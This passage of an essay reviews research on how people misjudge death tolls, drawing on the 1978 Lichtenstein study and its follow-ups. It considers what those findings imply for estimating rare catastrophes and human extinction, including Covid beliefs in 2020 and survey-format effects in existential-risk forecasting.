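None of this proves that remembered cases cause the judgments. The students chose first and recalled cases later, so those who had just called a disease common may have searched harder for examples. Pachur and colleagues acknowledge that testing for causation would require an experiment that changes what people remember.

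### Whether drama distorts judgments

The best-known claim about the secondary bias is that people overestimate dramatic causes of death because the media overreport them. Pachur tested this in 2024 with the three datasets that include both judgments and media coverage of the causes studied in 1978: the original American one, the German one from 2005 and the Swiss one from 2012.

Pachur classed 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as nondramatic, based on remarks by the 1978 researchers and by Combs and Slovic. Suicide and pregnancy fit neither class. This method is partly circular, because some of the remarks describe the results. For example, the 1978 researchers called botulism and tornadoes "sensational" when listing the causes that people had most overestimated. As a check, Pachur had 250 Americans rate how dramatic each cause is, and their ratings correlated at .70 with the two classes.

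Distortion here means the difference between a cause's true rank and its rank in the media or in people's judgments. The table gives Bayes factors, which compare how well two models fit the data, one in which drama matters and one in which it doesn't. Values above 3 support an effect of drama, values below 1/3 count against it, and those in between are inconclusive.

| Dataset | Distortion in the media | Distortion in judgments |
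|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 747 | 8.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941 | 0.22 |
| All three | 2,430 | 0.14 |

The evidence for distortion in the media is strong. The German figure is inconclusive with the two classes but rises to 62 with the drama ratings. The American figure of 747 relies on students' ratings of how often they had heard of each cause, but it is still 7.2 when based on the newspaper's count of deaths. People's judgments show the distortion only in the 1978 data. Across the three datasets, after allowing for true ranks, dramatic causes ranked higher than nondramatic ones by about a quarter of the list's length in the media, but by only 3% in people's judgments.

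Even in the 1978 data, drama predicted the residuals poorly. In the 50,000 group, 12 of the 22 dramatic causes lay above the curve, compared with 4 of the 16 nondramatic causes that have a residual. But nine dramatic causes lay below it, including drowning and lightning, with lightning at about a third of the curve's value.

The secondary bias certainly appears in the later data, but comparing a single pair of causes can make drama seem either decisive or irrelevant. In Germany, motor vehicle accidents and accidental falls each killed about 8,000 people a year, but the median estimates were 13,500 and 1,000. Drowning and tuberculosis each killed about 550, but the median estimates were 51 for drowning and 100 for tuberculosis, the less dramatic cause.

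Pachur's title is too strong in describing people's minds as "unbiased". Adding eight datasets that have judgments but no media measures makes the overall evidence inconclusive, with Bayes factors of 0.40 for the two classes and 0.67 for the ratings. The estimated effect of the ratings is small but reliably above zero. Drama may therefore influence judgments slightly, but far less than it influences the news.

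Deaths among people's own acquaintances were a better predictor. They helped predict judgments in all three datasets, even after allowing for the true ranks, with a combined Bayes factor of about 120. But in the 1978 analysis they correlated at only .19 with the residuals of the direct estimates. The weak correlation may be partly due to a crude scale, which recorded whether the students knew anyone who had died of a cause and how close that person was, but not how many such people they knew.

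## What the two biases imply for judging rare catastrophes

The 1978 study found that people overestimate rare causes of death, but it gives very little support to the conclusion that they also overestimate rare disasters such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. That conclusion may still be right for some disasters.

### Two meanings of "rare"

Lichtenstein and colleagues left causes with widely fluctuating tolls off their list. The rare causes on it, such as botulism, kill few people in a typical year. A catastrophe is rare in that it hardly ever happens, but it could kill so many people that its average yearly toll is high.

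Suppose an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million Americans. On average it kills 1,000 people a year, about as many as electrocution did in the 1970s. At that toll, the curve for the group given the 50,000 figure predicts an estimate of about 980, which is almost exactly right. If the event would kill 100 million, the average rises to 10,000 a year, but the predicted estimate rises only to about 3,200. Taken literally, the primary bias implies that people underestimate the worst catastrophes, even very unlikely ones.

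There is little reason to take it literally, though, because nobody could learn this toll the way people learn about electrocution. The chance that a 50-year record contains no such event is .9999 to the power of 50, or about 99.5%, and anyone who relied on that empty record would put the toll at zero. In the other 0.5% of cases, the record almost always contains one event, which makes the average 200,000 deaths a year, or 200 times too high. If people guessed 300 deaths a year, a researcher who compared this with an empty record would call it an overestimate, although it is less than a third of the real average.

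Fifty years without a catastrophe don't show that it is unlikely. Even if its yearly chance were 5.8% rather than 0.01%, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of it not happening in 50 years.

Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig (2010), in *Decisions From Experience and Statistical Probabilities*, describe a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. People can calculate some probabilities exactly, as with dice, and work out others from past cases, as a brewer does by counting broken bottles. But some events are so unusual that they can't validly be grouped with others, and people can only make a judgment. The 1978 study compared people's estimates with counts of past cases, which isn't possible for human extinction because there are no past cases to count.

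### Whether a given catastrophe is unlikely

The argument also assumes that the catastrophe is improbable, which is often what is in dispute. If someone puts the chance of a disaster at 5% and a critic replies that people overestimate unlikely events, the critic has already assumed that the true chance is below 5%, which needs separate evidence. The critic also can't conclude that an estimate is too high just because it is low. In the German data, very low individual guesses were too low on average.

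When the evidence is a scientific calculation, the calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake. If it does, the disaster's probability is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. The paper's test case was the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

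### Reasons to expect errors in either direction

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the two biases also affect judgments of hazards without statistics, such as recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They thought the effect might be even stronger there. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) gave a reason in *Facts vs. Fears*, arguing that merely discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to remember and imagine, and so makes it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. Leading DNA researchers had publicly raised the remote possibility that newly created organisms might cause contamination, and they soon regretted it. According to one account quoted in the paper, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". However, this is a story about a public debate, and nobody knew the true risk or measured what people believed.

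The availability heuristic can also make people complacent. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites the 1978 study but does not conclude from it that people overestimate catastrophes, and starts instead from floods. People refuse to buy flood insurance even when it is subsidized to far below a fair price. The geographer Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that people on flood plains struggle to imagine floods that have never occurred, and treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. Burton and colleagues reported in 1978 that dams and levees make floods less frequent but apparently give people a false sense of security, so that each flood does much more damage and the average yearly damage rises.

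Yudkowsky infers that people treat small hazards as an upper limit on how large a hazard can be, rather than extrapolating from them to larger ones. Extinction risks therefore "may tend to be underestimated", since humanity has never experienced extinction. A footnote mentions a possible near miss, the eruption of Toba around 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand survivors but happened long before writing existed.

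This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. People may decline flood insurance for reasons other than a low estimate of the risk, and none of these studies asked about extinction.

Yudkowsky also explains how people could overestimate a particular disaster and still underestimate the overall danger. Adding details to a story can make it seem more probable, even though they can only lower its probability. In a study by Tversky and Kahneman, professional analysts gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations than other analysts gave to the break alone. People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, for example, the chance of at least one is 52%. Humanity could die out in many ways, so people may overestimate the chance of a vivid scenario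 while underestimating the total risk of extinction.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

Experiments with gambles show the same contrast more clearly. Some participants read the odds, such as a 10% chance of winning $32. Others see only two boxes on a screen, and each click on a box draws one outcome from it. They can sample as long as they like before choosing a box for a final draw that pays real money. Hau and colleagues review studies in which people gave rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they sampled. In one problem, people could take 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points. Only 36% of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled.

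Small samples are part of the reason. People typically drew about seven times from each box, and 48% of the time an outcome with a 10% chance never appears in seven draws. But a marked gap remained even when people drew 100 times and estimated the probabilities very accurately. So the weight people give a rare outcome when choosing can differ from how likely they think it is.

By analogy with these gambles, people who rely on their own experience may neglect catastrophes, while people who read a stated probability may give it too much weight. The analogy is weak, though, because the "rare" outcomes in the gambles had probabilities of a few percent or more, and most of the studies looked at choices rather than estimates.

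### Beliefs about Covid in 2020

Covid is a more direct test, because it was new to everyone but scientists could soon estimate how deadly it was. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2023), in *Imagining the Future*, surveyed 4,525 Americans in three waves between May and December 2020. Participants estimated how many of 1,000 infected people would die. The median answer was 3.3% and the mean was 8.6%, while scientific estimates were about 0.68%. At least three-quarters of the answers were too high.

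People's estimates of their own risk, if infected, were more surprising.

| Age group | Mean estimate | Median estimate | Scientific estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 30 | 8% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 69 and over | 3.6% | 1% | 4.7% |

Bordalo and colleagues conclude that people have no mechanical tendency to overestimate or underestimate low probabilities. In the table, the young gave higher estimates than the old, even though they were in far less danger. The primary bias alone can't explain this, because under it estimates still rise with the true risk, only less steeply. The table does look a little like the primary bias in that the young overestimated a tiny risk and the old underestimated a larger one.

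Bordalo and colleagues propose that people imagine a new risk by drawing on memories that resemble it. Participants who had been in hospital in the past year for something other than Covid estimated the Covid death rate among others at 11.8%, while the remaining participants estimated it at 7.9%. Older people have many other experiences that compete for attention, which may make Covid deaths harder for them to imagine. A general tendency to give high numbers also seems to matter, since people who gave higher estimates of how many Americans have red hair also gave higher estimates for Covid.

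These are only correlations, but the researchers also ran an experiment on the risk of a major cyberattack. Prompting people to recall an experience raised their estimates more if the experience resembled a cyberattack, even when it came from an unrelated part of life. Pachur and colleagues had called for this kind of test. The result suggests that people may overestimate one new risk and underestimate another, depending on what each reminds them of.

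### How the question changes the answer

Whether people seem to overestimate a risk also depends on how researchers ask about it. In Fischhoff and MacGregor's study of lethality, 158 people each answered one of the four questions below for 20 conditions. The table shows the geometric means for three conditions, converted into deaths per 100,000 people with the condition.

| Question | Influenza | Diabetes | Heart attack |
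|---|---|---|---|
| How many die per 100,000 who have it? | 393 | 487 | 13,011 |
| How many die, given the number who have it? | 6 | 101 | 3,666 |
| How many survive for each person who dies? | 26 | 52 | 131 |
| How many survive, given the number who die? | 511 | 5,666 | 27,477 |
| Public health statistics | 6 | 800 | 16,250 |

People overestimated how deadly diabetes is by a factor of seven when asked one question and underestimated it by a factor of 15 when asked another. The researchers could at least use public health statistics to see which question led to the most accurate answers. On the whole, people came closest when they were told how many people have a condition and asked to estimate how many of them die.

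Estimates of the chance of human extinction differ far more, and there are no statistics to check them against. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament. The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with a record of accurate short-range predictions) put it at 1%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answer was 5%.

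It then asked people from the same sample again. This time they saw ten events with their odds, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Form of the question | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | 2% |
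| "1 in X", with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. With a world population of 8 billion, the first estimate amounts to an average of about 5 million deaths a year, and the second amounts to about seven.

The comparison changed both the examples and the format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance. So someone who wants to say that extinction is very unlikely might be content with 0.1% but find 1 in 1,000 alarmingly high. But this difference in format can hardly explain a factor of 750,000, so the examples probably mattered more.

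A further survey supports this. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the research director said that the institute had repeated the question without the lowest examples. Several people then chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have been anchoring on it, or they may just have meant that the risk is tiny.

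Percentages can be just as misleading. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%.

At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the new format on experts or superforecasters. An employee commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had well-thought-out views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That seems reasonable, but even a much smaller effect could move their answers by a factor of ten or a hundred. We can't tell from the surveys whether people overestimate extinction risk, because the same group gave both 5% and 1 in 15 million, and nobody knows the true figure.

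### The remedies proposed in 1978

Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested several ways to improve estimates, because warning people about the biases had failed. They thought statistical correction might be the best remedy for the primary bias. A researcher fits a curve to people's estimates of known death tolls and then uses it to correct their other estimates.

The result depends heavily on which curve the researcher uses. The German curve that predicts estimates from true tolls converts an estimate of 100 deaths into a true toll of about 95. The curve for the 1978 group given the 50,000 figure can't convert that estimate, because it predicts an estimate of about 186 even for a single true death.

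Researchers have no known death tolls from human extinction to fit a curve to. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasters of existential risk get only slow feedback on their accuracy. A researcher could use a curve fitted to ordinary causes of death, but that would work only if people made the same errors about extinction as about lightning and diabetes.

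Another proposal, from Selvidge in 1972, was to mark familiar events on the answer scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues cautioned that this requires events that people already rank correctly. Lightning and botulism, for instance, would make poor markers because most of their participants ranked the two in the wrong order.

The institute's ten examples were markers of this kind. If people already believe that extinction is less likely than death by lightning, the markers can help them express that belief as a number, but they provide no evidence that it is true. The choice of markers can also largely determine the answer people give.

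Researchers can at least test different ways of asking about low probabilities by using rare events whose frequency they know, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, in early results from a few hundred people, some ways produced more accurate answers than others. But those ways of asking may not produce more accurate answers about extinction.

Decomposition is the only one of these remedies that can produce a new estimate when nobody knows the frequency. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon found in 1975 that people estimate better when they break a question into parts they know more about. To estimate deaths in car accidents, for example, someone could multiply the population by the number of trips per person and the chance of a fatal injury on each trip. An analyst could estimate the risk of accidental nuclear war from the number of false alarms each year and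 the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch. But the chance of a launch would still be a guess, and errors in the parts multiply. If each of five factors is half its true value, the estimate is 32 times too low.

People also tend to overlook causes that aren't on the list. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed three branches, that share should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did hardly any better, even though they had seen most of the ways a car can fail. Nobody has seen most of the ways a global catastrophe could begin, so an analyst's estimate of the total risk may be low only because it leaves out the most likely cause.
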